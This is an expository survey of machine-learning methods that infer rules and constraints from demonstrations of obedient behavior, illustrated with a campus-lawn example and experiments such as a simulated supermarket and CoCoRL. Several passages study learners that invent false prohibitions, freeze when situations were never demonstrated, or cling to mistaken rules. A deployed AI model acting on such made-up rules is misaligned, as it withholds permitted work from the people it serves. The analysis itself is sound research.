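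*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits the behavior of a noisily rational expert. Each such reward is a shaping term plus λ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and λ measures how noisy the expert is. If λ is 1 and walkers are free to use the lawn, the log probabilities of the lawn and the gravel are −0.33 and −1.33. They differ by 1, the number of minutes that the lawn saves. We can therefore work out how much worse one route is than another from how often walkers take each.

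The logarithm of an action's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a prohibition that nobody ever breaks corresponds to an infinite penalty. The formula therefore treats a prohibition as the limit of stronger and stronger dislikes, and no point on that scale separates dislikes from rules.

This also causes a practical problem for learners that just look for the best fit. The larger the penalty on the lawn, the more probable an empty lawn becomes, so the best-fitting penalty is infinite whether the learner has seen one walk or 20. Kim and colleagues describe a similar tendency in constraint learning, which typically forbids everything the expert didn't do.

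*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that requirements such as a self-driving car's duty not to hit pedestrians are more naturally expressed as hard constraints than as penalties. That is a good reason for an engineer to write the rule as a constraint, but it doesn't help a learner tell whether people who avoid something are following such a rule. To infer that, constraint inference methods rely on the gains that demonstrators passed up.

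### Formulas that fit every record

A learner that writes its rules in linear temporal logic faces the same problem, even though no probabilities are involved. Most methods for learning such formulas use both trajectories that satisfy the rule (positive examples) and trajectories that break it (negative examples). Recordings of obedient people contain only positive examples, and collecting negative ones can be dangerous. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) mentions medical devices that could injure patients and self-driving cars that could hit pedestrians.

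Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call learning from positive examples alone an inherently ill-posed problem. The shortest formula that fits any set of examples is `true`, which permits every trajectory. A formula at the other extreme describes each recorded trajectory and forbids all others. The formula `always (not grass)` lies between the two, as do many others that fit the examples equally well.

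A learner can discover from more examples that a formula is too strict, because the next obedient walker may do something it excludes. But obedient walkers can't reveal that a formula is too permissive, since everything they do satisfies both that formula and the true rule. Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no learning method is guaranteed to eventually find the exact formula from positive examples alone, even with an unlimited supply of them.

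The learner therefore needs a preference of its own. Roy and colleagues limit the size of the formula, measured by the number of different subformulas it contains. Within that limit, they look for a formula that fits all the examples and is as strict as possible, meaning that no other formula within the limit that fits them is strictly stronger. The preference for strictness keeps the search from stopping at `true`, but without the size limit the search would end with a list of the examples.

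The faster algorithm starts from `true` and uses a solver to find another formula that fits the examples and excludes something the current one allows. If the new formula is stricter overall, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the algorithm constructs a trajectory to serve as a negative example and searches again. It stops when the solver finds no further candidates. These negative examples come from the preference for strict formulas. Nobody observed them, and no authority declared them to be violations.

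Several formulas can pass the test, but the algorithm returns only one. Suppose again that all 20 walkers took the gravel. Both the prohibition `always (not grass)` and the obligation `eventually gravel` fit. Neither implies the other, since a walk could include both surfaces, so the algorithm can't choose between them by preferring the stricter formula. If it preferred the shorter one, it would return the obligation, which has two subformulas while the prohibition has three. But if the engineer had recorded "off the grass" as a basic statement, the prohibition would be `always off-grass`, and the two would tie. The result therefore depends on the engineer's choice of vocabulary, which shouldn't decide what people are obliged to do.

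Roy and colleagues tested their method on 12 formulas of common types, such as "p never happens" and "p eventually happens". For each one, they generated 10,000 positive examples, each 10 steps long, and used the algorithms to search for formulas with up to 10 subformulas. The faster algorithm found a formula at least as strict as the original in 5 of the 12 cases, and a simpler algorithm did so in 3. In the remaining cases, the learned formula allowed some trajectories that the original excludes, so a robot relying on it could break the rule without detecting it. The 5 successes may include formulas that are too strict, which the test also counts. Part of the shortfall arose because the researchers saved computing time by limiting how far ahead the faster algorithm compares formulas, which removed its guarantee of finding the strictest one. Even with that guarantee, the strictest short formula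 need not be the true one.

Another approach is to compare the demonstrations with random behavior. Roy and colleagues mention a 2017 method by Kasenberg and Scheutz that looks for short formulas separating the two. A walker who picked one of the three routes at random would cross the lawn a third of the time, so 20 walks without a crossing would be about 3,300 times as probable under a ban as under random choice. This is the same likelihood ratio as before, with p equal to one third. It is only evidence that people don't choose routes at random. When the alternative to a ban was that people dislike the grass by 6 minutes, the same 20 walks gave a ratio of 1.14.

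In another experiment, Roy and colleagues learned formulas from 10,000 recordings of a simulated drone. According to one formula, whenever the drone changes its yaw angle (the direction it points in), it also changes its roll angle (its sideways tilt). The formula is useful for describing the drone's behavior, which was their aim. But aircraft commonly tilt to turn, so the regularity probably comes from how the drone flies. Written in LTL, the formula has the same form as a traffic rule requiring drivers to signal whenever they change lanes.

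## Treating what is always done as required and what is never done as forbidden

The simplest way to choose among the rules that fit a record of behavior is to treat whatever people always do as required and whatever they never do as forbidden. A learner that does this and copies law-abiding people will rarely break a rule in familiar situations, but it will infer many rules that don't exist.

### An algorithm for labeling actions

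Scheutz and Little turn this idea into an algorithm. They assume that all demonstrators obey the same rules and that every action has its intended result. The algorithm keeps a list of obligations and a list of permissions, both empty at first, and goes through the demonstrations one step at a time:

1. If a demonstrator acts in a state that has no entry on either list, the algorithm records the action as obligatory there.
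2. If the action is already on a list for that state, nothing changes.
3. If the lists contain only other actions for that state, the algorithm records those actions and the new one as permitted. Two people who obey the same rules did different things there, so neither action can be obligatory.

Any action that nobody takes in a state counts as forbidden there, unless the learner receives an instruction or other evidence to the contrary. Here is the result for three walks from the campus gate to the library:

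| Walk | Route | Labels at the gate | Labels halfway along the gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gravel | Gravel obligatory, lawn and road forbidden | Walking on obligatory, turning back forbidden |
| 2 | Gravel | No change | No change |
| 3 | Road | Gravel and road permitted, lawn forbidden | No change |

If the only rule is a ban on crossing the lawn, the labels at the gate are correct after the third walk. But halfway along the gravel, the algorithm will keep labeling walking on as obligatory until someone turns back there in a demonstration.

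The algorithm drops a false obligation after a single counterexample. If only the lawn is forbidden and walkers are noisily rational, about 5 percent of them take the road. The chance that the algorithm still labels the gravel obligatory is 38 percent after 20 walks and less than 1 percent after 100. False prohibitions can last much longer. If crossing the lawn is permitted but people dislike the grass as much as 12 extra minutes of walking, it takes about 63,000 walks on average before someone crosses.

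The algorithm never withdraws a permission, so it depends heavily on the assumption that everyone obeys the rules. If the demonstrations include even one person trespassing on a lawn, the algorithm will permanently treat walking on that lawn as permitted.

### The supermarket experiment

Scheutz and Little tested the algorithm in a simulated supermarket, where the first task was to walk from any point in the store to the shopping baskets. The demonstrator was a software agent they had trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The agent gained 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and lost 1 point per time step and 50 for every rule it broke. It practiced for 2,500 rounds and then supplied 1,000 demonstrations.

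The store is a grid of 437 squares, of which 88 are inaccessible or next to the baskets. In 278 of the remaining 349 squares, or 80 percent, the algorithm found an "obligated" action.

A new learner that had to respect these labels reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, while an unrestricted learner needed about 1,500 rounds to do well. Most of the difference is unsurprising, because the restricted learner had no decision to make in the 278 squares. The comparison also leaves out the 2,500 rounds used to train the demonstrator, though this wouldn't matter to an engineer who already had recordings of human shoppers.

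### Duties and short routes

The paper's appendix can be used to test Scheutz and Little's caveat that an "obligated" action may only be the best one available. It lists the 12 rules that the simulation enforces, all of them prohibitions. For example, shoppers must not run into walls, objects or one another, or leave through the entrance. Prohibitions can together create a duty if they leave only one permitted action, but these rarely do. A shopper can stand still for a moment almost anywhere, although lingering too close to the exit breaks a rule. Even a shopper who had to keep moving could usually go back the way she came. So almost none of the 278 labels can mark a real duty.

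The rules don't require shoppers to go this way even when fetching a basket, since a shopper who takes a longer route to the baskets breaks none of them. So the label is wrong even if it is read as applying only to that task, as each obligation does.

The labels mostly reflect the habits of the one trained agent that produced all 1,000 demonstrations. It lost a point at every step, so it learned short routes, and where two routes were equally short it could settle on one. A thousand different shoppers would probably have chosen a variety of moves in far more squares, and the algorithm would have labeled those moves permitted instead of obligatory.

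Repeated behavior is strong evidence of a requirement only when people would otherwise have preferred to do something else. When all 20 walkers took the gravel, the evidence was only 2.6 to 1 in favor of a rule requiring the gravel over a rule that only banned the lawn, because the gravel was the quickest route that avoided the lawn. If the road took 2 minutes instead of 6, most walkers would prefer it to the gravel, and the same 20 walks on the gravel would favor the requirement by more than 100 billion to 1. Duties are therefore easier to identify from things that people keep doing but that a planner ignoring the rules would skip. Paying at the checkout is an example, because a shopper who cared only about getting food home quickly would leave without paying.

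Scheutz and Little have a second algorithm for finding more general rules. They applied it to two complete shopping trips with different shopping lists. It finds the squares that both trips visited and checks what changed between one shared square and the next. Neither shopper had a basket at one shared square, but both had one after leaving it, so the algorithm generates the candidate rule that shoppers must have a basket at some point. In the same way, it derives duties to put something in the basket, pay and reach the exit.

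Only the duty to pay comes from a rule. Leaving with unpaid food is one of the 12 violations, so anyone who takes food out must pay first, but someone who leaves empty-handed owes nothing. No rule requires a basket. The researchers had given the agent a plan that included picking one up, and a training round ended whenever the agent failed a step of its plan. The algorithm recovered that plan and labeled its steps obligations. Scheutz and Little want robots to use such rules to explain themselves, as in "I had to pay before leaving the store". That explanation would be true, but the learned rules could also lead a robot to say, falsely, that it had to take a basket.

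### Situations that nobody demonstrated

The first algorithm has no labels for places that no demonstrator entered, so every action there counts as forbidden. If a cyclist knocked a delivery robot onto the lawn, the robot would have no permitted move, not even one off the grass. Scheutz and Little assume that such accidents don't happen, but suggest that a robot in this position could try actions until it got back to a familiar state.

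Sulc measured how often this problem arises at the simulated pedestrian crossing. One of the models was a lookup table that permitted exactly the moves that the 300 compliant drivers made. About 81 of the 216 situations never came up in the demonstrations, so the table permitted no move in them. In a test where pedestrians also stood on or near the crosswalk during a green light, the table caught every violation, but it also flagged every driver who correctly waited for them. Overall, it wrongly flagged 79 percent of the compliant drivers, compared with 20 percent for the network that also had a written rule and the assumption that some move is always permitted. In situations close to the demonstrations, however, the table did as well as any other model.

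Even demonstrated actions can break a rule when a robot combines them in a new way. Suppose one shopper pauses briefly beside the supermarket exit and another walks on. If the states record only a shopper's position, the algorithm permits both actions, so a robot could pause there repeatedly until it blocked the exit. Scheutz and Little argue that no action that complies with the learned labels can violate a rule, but this is true only if the rules depend only on the current state and action.

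### Comparing people with a planner

Most things people never do are irrelevant to their goals. Nobody on the way to the library climbs the trees, but that doesn't mean a rule forbids it. Oren and Meneguzzi's method avoids many such false prohibitions by considering only actions that would have served the person's goal. They designed it for societies where violations are rare. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that methods that learn from sanctions are difficult to apply in such societies.

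The method first uses a plan recognizer, a program that infers a person's goal from a series of actions. A planner then lists the other ways to reach that goal. For example, if a traveler flew from Aberdeen to Paris via Amsterdam, the alternatives might include a connection in London.

The method starts with a list of every possible obligation and, after each recording, removes those that the person didn't meet while pursuing the goal in question. The list of prohibitions starts empty. The method adds whatever appears in the alternative plans but not in the recorded one, and removes anything that appears in any recording. If travelers to Paris could connect in London but never do, a ban on connecting there stays on the list.

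For the three walks from the gate, this labels the three routes the same way as Scheutz and Little's algorithm, including, after the first walk, a false obligation to take the gravel. Oren and Meneguzzi report that a small number of runs produced many false obligations when they tried an implementation on a simulated road network.

Observing more runs doesn't remove all the mistakenly inferred obligations. Every walk to the library passes through its door, so passing through the door stays on the list of obligations however many people the camera records. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest that some of the remaining obligations may be informal conventions, which people follow because they have no other plan or because the alternatives are worse. They also acknowledge that differences in the cost of actions can create false positives, and they leave both problems to future work.

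A real prohibition can also produce a false one. In their example, the rules forbid the only two grid squares that lead to a third. Nobody enters the third square, so the method classifies it as forbidden too. They consider this harmless in practice, since agents that obey the real rules couldn't get there anyway. But suppose the third square is a bench in the middle of the lawn, and the gardener then lays a path to it. Visitors may now sit on the bench, but a robot that learned from the old recordings would still refuse to deliver anything there.

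To handle violations, Oren and Meneguzzi add a version that divides the number of times people avoided an action by the number of times they took it, and accepts a prohibition on the action if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose that out of 200 walkers, 188 take the gravel, 10 take the road and 2 ignore a ban and cross the lawn. The lawn scores 198/2, or 99, and the road scores 190/10, or 19, so a threshold of 50 separates them correctly. But if crossing were permitted and people disliked it as much as 6 extra minutes, about one walker in 200 would cross. The lawn would then score about 199, higher than when it was forbidden, so the same threshold would wrongly classify a strong dislike as a prohibition.

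### Mixtures of demonstrated behavior

A robot can also stay close to what people did without deciding which rules they were following. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm, CoCoRL, that works this way. The demonstrators must all obey the same rules, but they can have different goals, which the algorithm doesn't need to know.

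CoCoRL treats a rule as a limit on some average cost. Suppose visitors may spend at most ξ seconds per trip on the grass, on average. Write J(π) for the average under policy π. If two walkers follow policies π₁ and π₂ that obey the rule, a robot can follow π₁ with probability λ and π₂ the rest of the time. Its average is then

J = λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂) ≤ ξ,

because a weighted average of two numbers below the limit is also below the limit. The argument works for any number of demonstrators and rules, and it works even if the robot doesn't know ξ. CoCoRL therefore treats every mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe and chooses the one that earns the most reward on the robot's own task. If nobody steps on the grass, no mixture does either.

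Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies has this guarantee. If one walker averages 8 seconds on the grass and the other none, the true limit might be 10 seconds or exactly 8, so a robot that averaged 9 might exceed it. More generally, for any policy outside the mixtures, some combination of rules and goals would explain all the demonstrations and make that policy a violation. The robot therefore can't safely use policies outside the mixtures, though they may still be permitted.

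In 10-by-10 grid worlds, CoCoRL consistently obeyed the constraints, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning violated them. Lindner and colleagues also tested CoCoRL on a simulated road intersection with rules on matters such as speed and distance from other cars. It learned from cars turning left or right and then had to drive straight on. It consistently drove safely, and with around 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. Sometimes, though, the search found no acceptable policy among the mixtures, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

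Kim and colleagues object that this approach treats all unseen behavior as unsafe. They argue that a learner that can only replay what experts did can't generalize meaningfully and may do extremely badly on a new task. The intersection results show that this objection is too strong. CoCoRL compares policies by their averages on features chosen by an engineer, such as speed or time on the grass, so it accepts an action that nobody demonstrated if the averages match those of some mixture of demonstrations. For example, if the features record only minutes on pavement and minutes on grass, the robot may use a paved side path that no walker took. The guarantee therefore depends on the features covering everything the rules are about, and with these features the robot would miss a rule reserving the side path for staff.

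But the objection holds for tasks far from those in the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that CoCoRL eventually does as well as the true rules allow only when the demonstrators' goals are varied enough and the new tasks come from the same distribution as those goals. If people on the recordings go only to the library and the café, no mixture of their routes will get a robot with a parcel to a greenhouse in the middle of the lawn. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using known rewards and demonstrations of many tasks to learn a constraint that applies to new tasks.

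Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe a dilemma between policies that avoid everything undemonstrated and policies that seek high rewards through states that may be unsafe. Methods that judge whole trajectories can be especially strict because they multiply the probabilities that each step is safe. A trajectory of 50 steps, each 95 percent likely to be safe, scores only 8 percent. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead evaluate one step at a time. Their algorithm discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in the most similar familiar state. The learner can therefore still take an unfamiliar step but has no particular reason to prefer it, and a robot that has left the familiar states can learn which actions lead back to them.

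### Caution without belief

It can be sensible to avoid an action that is probably permitted. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that assign a probability to each possible rule and, in one version, comply with every rule whose probability exceeds a threshold. This may be appropriate when the consequences of a violation are serious enough.

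Suppose crossing the lawn would save the delivery robot 1 minute and breaking a ban would be as bad as losing 60 minutes. Crossing is worthwhile only if the probability of a ban is below 1 in 60, or 1.7 percent. If the robot initially considers a dislike equivalent to losing 6 minutes three times as likely as a ban, and considers no other explanation, the probability of a ban after 20 walks without a crossing is about 28 percent. The robot should therefore stay off the lawn, even though it thinks crossing is probably allowed.

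If the gravel path closes, crossing saves 4 minutes and the threshold rises to about 7 percent, so the robot should still take the road. But if it is carrying a defibrillator to someone who has collapsed in the library, it should cross, because saving those 4 minutes is worth far more than the expected harm of a violation, which is 28 percent of 60, or about 17 ordinary minutes. A robot that had stored only the label "forbidden" couldn't make this calculation, because it would no longer have the probability.

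The right default therefore depends on the action. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) let an AI agent treat acts as either forbidden by default (residual prohibition) or permitted by default (natural liberty) when a person hasn't expressed a view. They consider residual prohibition more reasonable for sensitive acts, such as sharing someone's medical information, and natural liberty more reasonable for simple acts, such as walking or sitting. Sitting in the wrong chair is easy to correct, but wrongly sharing a medical record can't be undone.

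Caution works best when people have already demonstrated an acceptable way of doing the job. Taking the gravel delays the robot by only a minute, though over hundreds of deliveries it loses far more time than it would take to ask the gardener. Caution works worst when doing nothing is a violation. A car that stands still before an intersection may be safe, but one that stops on the crosswalk at Sulc's simulated crossing breaks a rule. If drivers must pull onto the grass to let an ambulance pass and no ambulance came by during the recordings, a robot that avoids everything undemonstrated will block the road.

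A mistaken prohibition is also hard to unlearn, because a robot that never crosses the lawn never finds out that nobody would have objected. It can only learn this by watching others, and current AI models are poor at that. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden rules, where anyone who broke a rule was visibly sanctioned. The models' beliefs about the rules improved most after their own violations and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and gave it up only when it was sanctioned itself. A learner that treated every unpunished action as permitted would have dropped the belief after the first of those moves.

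The difference between caution and belief also affects what a robot tells people. A guide robot that stays off the lawn to be safe shouldn't tell visitors that crossing is forbidden. If a visitor asks, it can truthfully say only that it has never seen anyone cross and doesn't know why.

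## Forbidden, or merely not worth doing

A learner can avoid many of the false prohibitions that come from forbidding everything undemonstrated if it counts an omission as evidence only when the omitted action would have been better for the demonstrator. The benefit a demonstrator gave up by not taking a better available action is called a forgone gain. Suppose a robot sees people take a gravel path and never sees anyone cross the lawn, which is a minute quicker. It can still work out that everyone who took the gravel gave up a minute, and this is evidence that crossing the lawn is forbidden. Nobody took a ten-minute detour past the boathouse either, but the detour would have gained them nothing, so we don't need a rule to explain why nobody took it.

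Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers constraints from demonstrations, relies on this comparison. As Liu and colleagues describe it, an algorithm repeatedly plans the best behavior under the constraints it has inferred so far, compares the plan with the demonstrations, and forbids places where the plan goes but the demonstrators don't. On the campus, the first plan crosses the lawn, which none of the walkers did, so the algorithm forbids the lawn. The next plan takes the gravel, as the walkers did, and the algorithm stops. It never forbids the boathouse detour, because no plan takes it.

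The algorithm needs the demonstrators' goal as an input. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a modest requirement. They argue that most reward functions combine one thing the agent should do with various things it should not, and that the thing to do is often easy to write down. For the walkers, it might be to reach the library quickly.

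### The constraint that removes the most

Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry gave the comparison a probabilistic form in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a nominal model, which contains the possible moves and the reward but not the unknown constraints. Demonstrators are noisily rational, so the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

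P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Adding a constraint set C removes every trajectory that enters a forbidden state or uses a forbidden action. The sum shrinks to Z(C), and the remaining trajectories become more probable. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

if C excludes none of them, and zero if it excludes any. The numerator doesn't depend on C. If all constraint sets are equally likely beforehand, the best one therefore makes Z(C) as small as possible. In other words, it removes the most probability from the nominal model without excluding a demonstration.

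Suppose that all 20 walkers took the gravel and that the reward is minus one point per minute. The table compares four candidate constraints.

| Forbidden | Share of walks removed | Demonstrations excluded | Likelihood compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 72% | 0 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Road | 1% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Lawn and road | 73% | 0 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Gravel | 27% | 20 | 0 |

Forbidding the lawn accounts for nearly all of the improvement in likelihood. But forbidding the road as well raises the likelihood a little further, and a learner that may combine constraints freely will always end up forbidding everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, choosing whichever removes the most of the remaining probability. After i steps, this greedy search has removed at least a fraction 1 − ((i−1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints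 could remove, and that fraction is never less than 63 percent.

The search stops when the next constraint would improve the fit too little. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts exactly the observed mix of trajectories and grows as the prediction gets worse. On the campus, the divergence starts at 1.33. Forbidding the lawn reduces it to 0.05, and forbidding the road as well would reduce it to zero. That second improvement is below Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm stops after forbidding the lawn and leaves the road open.

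A constraint that removes a share p of the remaining probability improves the fit by −ln(1 − p), however many demonstrations there are, so the threshold of 0.1 rejects any constraint that removes less than about 9.5 percent. Among people who stay off the lawn, only about 5 percent would take the road if it were allowed, so the algorithm would miss a real ban on the road even after a million walks. The same threshold is lax when there are few demonstrations, because an improvement of 0.1 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 2.7 after 10 walks, compared with 22,000 after 100. An engineer with a large data set could lower the threshold to look for rules against things people seldom want to do.

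### Grid squares and human walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agent had to get from one bottom corner to the other by a short route, moving in any of eight directions. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified constraints on states, on actions and on a feature of some squares, all of which matched the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move takes the agent away from its goal, so the agent would be expected to avoid it even without a ban.

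They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations and measured the proportion of inferred constraints that were false. This proportion fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the recordings very closely while containing many false constraints. A handful of walkers will miss many squares they would willingly have used, and the algorithm can improve its fit by forbidding those squares.

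In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm didn't mark every square of the obstacle, but the squares it marked made all the obstacle's other squares unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares outside the obstacle. A lower threshold might have completed the outline, at the risk of adding more false squares.

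This is encouraging evidence that people's detours reveal where they won't go. But the volunteers were avoiding an object, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can detect a rule.

### One walker on the grass

A single violation can make the method miss a true constraint, because any constraint that a demonstration violates has a likelihood of zero. Suppose that one of 200 walkers crosses the lawn. If crossing were allowed and nobody minded the grass, about 144 of them would have crossed. If one person in a hundred ignores bans, this record is more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as probable under a ban as in that case, but the algorithm still cannot infer the ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem and suggest that future work could allow for constraints that people occasionally violate.

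McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, relax the method to allow for accidents. A demonstrator may take an action that has a small chance of ending in a forbidden state, so a walker on an icy path could risk slipping onto the grass without disproving the ban. They tested this version on 100 simulated demonstrations in which one move in ten went in a random wrong direction. The algorithm had found the true constraints by its fifth step, but at the sixth it wrongly picked a constraint at the edge of the area the demonstrators had used.

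Deliberate violations remain a problem because the method sets the tolerated risk for each state just high enough to allow every demonstration. If a demonstrator deliberately takes an action with a 90 percent chance of ending up on the grass, the tolerated risk for the grass rises to 90 percent and the ban excludes almost nothing.

### Better-paying routes that nobody took

Scobee and Sastry were building on a method with a simpler logic. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator found the cheapest trajectory that the rules allow. Any cheaper trajectory must then break a rule. Their algorithm works as follows:

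1. Start from a demonstration and alter it at random, keeping only versions that are physically possible, reach the same goal and cost less.
2. Divide the space into cells, and mark every cell on a demonstrated trajectory as safe.
3. Find a set of unsafe cells that includes at least one cell from each cheaper trajectory.

A cell is certainly unsafe if every solution to step 3 includes it.

A long shortcut provides little information about where the forbidden part is. If walkers avoid a shortcut across 40 squares of grass, we can conclude only that at least one of those squares is off limits. But if they follow the gravel path around a corner of the lawn when they could cut across a single square, that square must be forbidden. The algorithm therefore also samples alternatives to short stretches of a demonstration, as does a follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from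 Demonstrations* (2019).

Chou and colleagues show how much it helps to consider trajectories more efficient than the demonstrated ones. Their example is a grid of 25 squares, which has about 34 million possible sets of unsafe squares. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 of these sets, and adding the more efficient trajectories leaves 3. Further demonstrations could not reduce the number, because two squares remain uncertain and every more efficient trajectory that passes through one of them also passes through the other.

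They also prove a limit on what can be learned with certainty. If each step covers at most a certain distance, the learner can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within that distance of the edge of the unsafe region. To reach the middle of a forbidden lawn, a walker has to cross its edge, so a ban on the edge alone would explain why nobody took the shortcut.

People don't always find the lowest-cost route, so the method can allow a margin. In a driving simulator, people steered around a box and between trees. The researchers treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if its cost was below 90 percent of the demonstrated one's. Between 90 and 100 percent, the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from one to zero. As they expected, the learned map was less accurate than in the other experiments. Searching for lower-cost trajectories also becomes difficult on long tasks. Kim and colleagues,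 who adapted the method for comparison with their own, searched over policies instead.

The same reasoning helps to detect formulas in linear temporal logic that are too permissive, which the demonstrator's obedience alone can't reveal. If a formula allows a plan that takes less effort than the one the demonstrator chose, a learner that assumes an efficient demonstrator can reject the formula. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use this to learn rules from compliant demonstrations alone. In one example, a robot barista must fill a cup, then grasp it, then deliver it. Filling the cup takes effort that a demonstrator would have saved if she were free to deliver it empty, so the method can identify obligations as well as prohibitions. Under mild assumptions, it returns the shortest formula consistent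 with the demonstrations, if there is one.

### Simulating the alternatives

All these methods need a way to work out what would have happened on the routes not taken. Some let a robot try them, which is dangerous when the constraint concerns collisions. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe a method called Counterfactual KKT that simulates them instead. "KKT" stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who gave their names to a set of conditions that the best solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies. If we picture a constraint as a force that keeps the demonstrator out of the forbidden region, the conditions are:

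- The demonstration breaks no constraint.
- The force only ever pushes away from the forbidden region.
- It acts only where the demonstration touches the region's edge.
- Wherever a small, physically possible change of course would have increased the reward, the force exactly cancels the gain.

If a walker closely follows the edge of a lawn when a step to the left would have shortened the walk, there must be a constraint on the left. The learner trains a neural network to represent a constraint that roughly satisfies conditions like this one throughout the demonstrations.

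The conditions apply only along the demonstrated trajectories, so they provide little information about states farther away. To cover those states, the learner first uses the demonstrations to train a model of how actions change the state. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, makes 64 versions by adding random noise to the actions, and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the versions that appear to earn more than the original, counting both the reward during those steps and the estimated reward afterward. The network then learns to classify these versions as violations.

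Zhang and colleagues prove that this works if the model and the reward estimates are exact and the demonstrator's behavior is the best the constraints allow. If an altered version of that behavior earned more without breaking a constraint, the demonstrator's behavior would not have been the best allowed. So every version that earns more must break a constraint at some point.

None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, so the researchers checked the selected versions against the true constraints in five tasks with simulated walking and running robots. Between 92 and 100 percent of the versions contained a violation. Violations came earlier when the reward conflicted more directly with the constraint. In one task, the robot was rewarded for moving forward but had to stay below a speed limit, and 87 percent of the selected versions were already too fast after the first step. In another,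 the robot was rewarded for speed in either direction but had to stay out of an area behind it. None of the selected versions had entered the area after one step, but 83 percent were in it at the end.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Counterfactual KKT, with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed recordings but needs some from policies that may break the constraint. In four simulated mazes, they divided the area that was both truly forbidden and predicted to be forbidden by the area that was either. The average was 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the five robot tasks, policies trained with Counterfactual KKT's constraints committed 35 to 97 percent fewer violations, although they earned less reward in three of them. Counterfactual KKT can learn the constraint without unsafe data, but the researchers also trained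 these policies on the mixed recordings, which included unsafe data, after using the learned constraint to filter out the steps it classified as unsafe.

Neither half of the method works well alone. When the researchers used only the simulated alternatives, the learned constraint rejected every step in a set of test recordings, including the safe ones. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive in four of the five tasks. A learner given only the alternatives that would have been rewarding can rank places by how likely they are to be forbidden, but it needs the demonstrations to set the threshold.

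### Comparing people with random behavior

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) needs no reward, because it compares the demonstrators with an agent that acts at random. It measures how well each satisfies an LTL formula by the violation cost. This is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. If a walker takes three steps on the grass, the violation cost of `always (not grass)` is about 3. One violation by a demonstrator therefore makes the formula fit slightly worse but doesn't rule it out.

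The learner also measures a formula's complexity by counting its symbols. It keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and simplicity, and the engineer then chooses among them. Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas using genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates. They considered only formulas that begin with "always" and ran the search 20 times in each of two test domains.

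SlimChance has a good state and a bad state, and trying to reach the good state works 1 percent of the time, while not trying never works. The demonstrator's rule was `always good`, so she kept trying and nearly always failed. When the learner used only the states she reached, it recovered this rule in 2 of 20 runs and returned a formula that nothing can satisfy in the other 18. When it instead used her actions, and so the outcomes she could expect, it recovered the rule in all 20. A learner that uses only outcomes can miss an obligation that people are trying hard to meet.

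In CleaningWorld, a robot with a small battery had to vacuum until the room was clean. In every run, the learner instead returned `always roomClean` and `always (eventually roomClean)`. Both are simpler than the true rule, and the first fits the demonstrations slightly worse than it does, the second slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the simpler formulas, `always roomClean` in particular, may describe the robot better than the true rule, since they lead to the same behavior. But the obligations differ, because if someone else cleans the room while the robot waits, the robot has broken the rule to vacuum until the room is clean, but not a rule that the room should eventually be clean.

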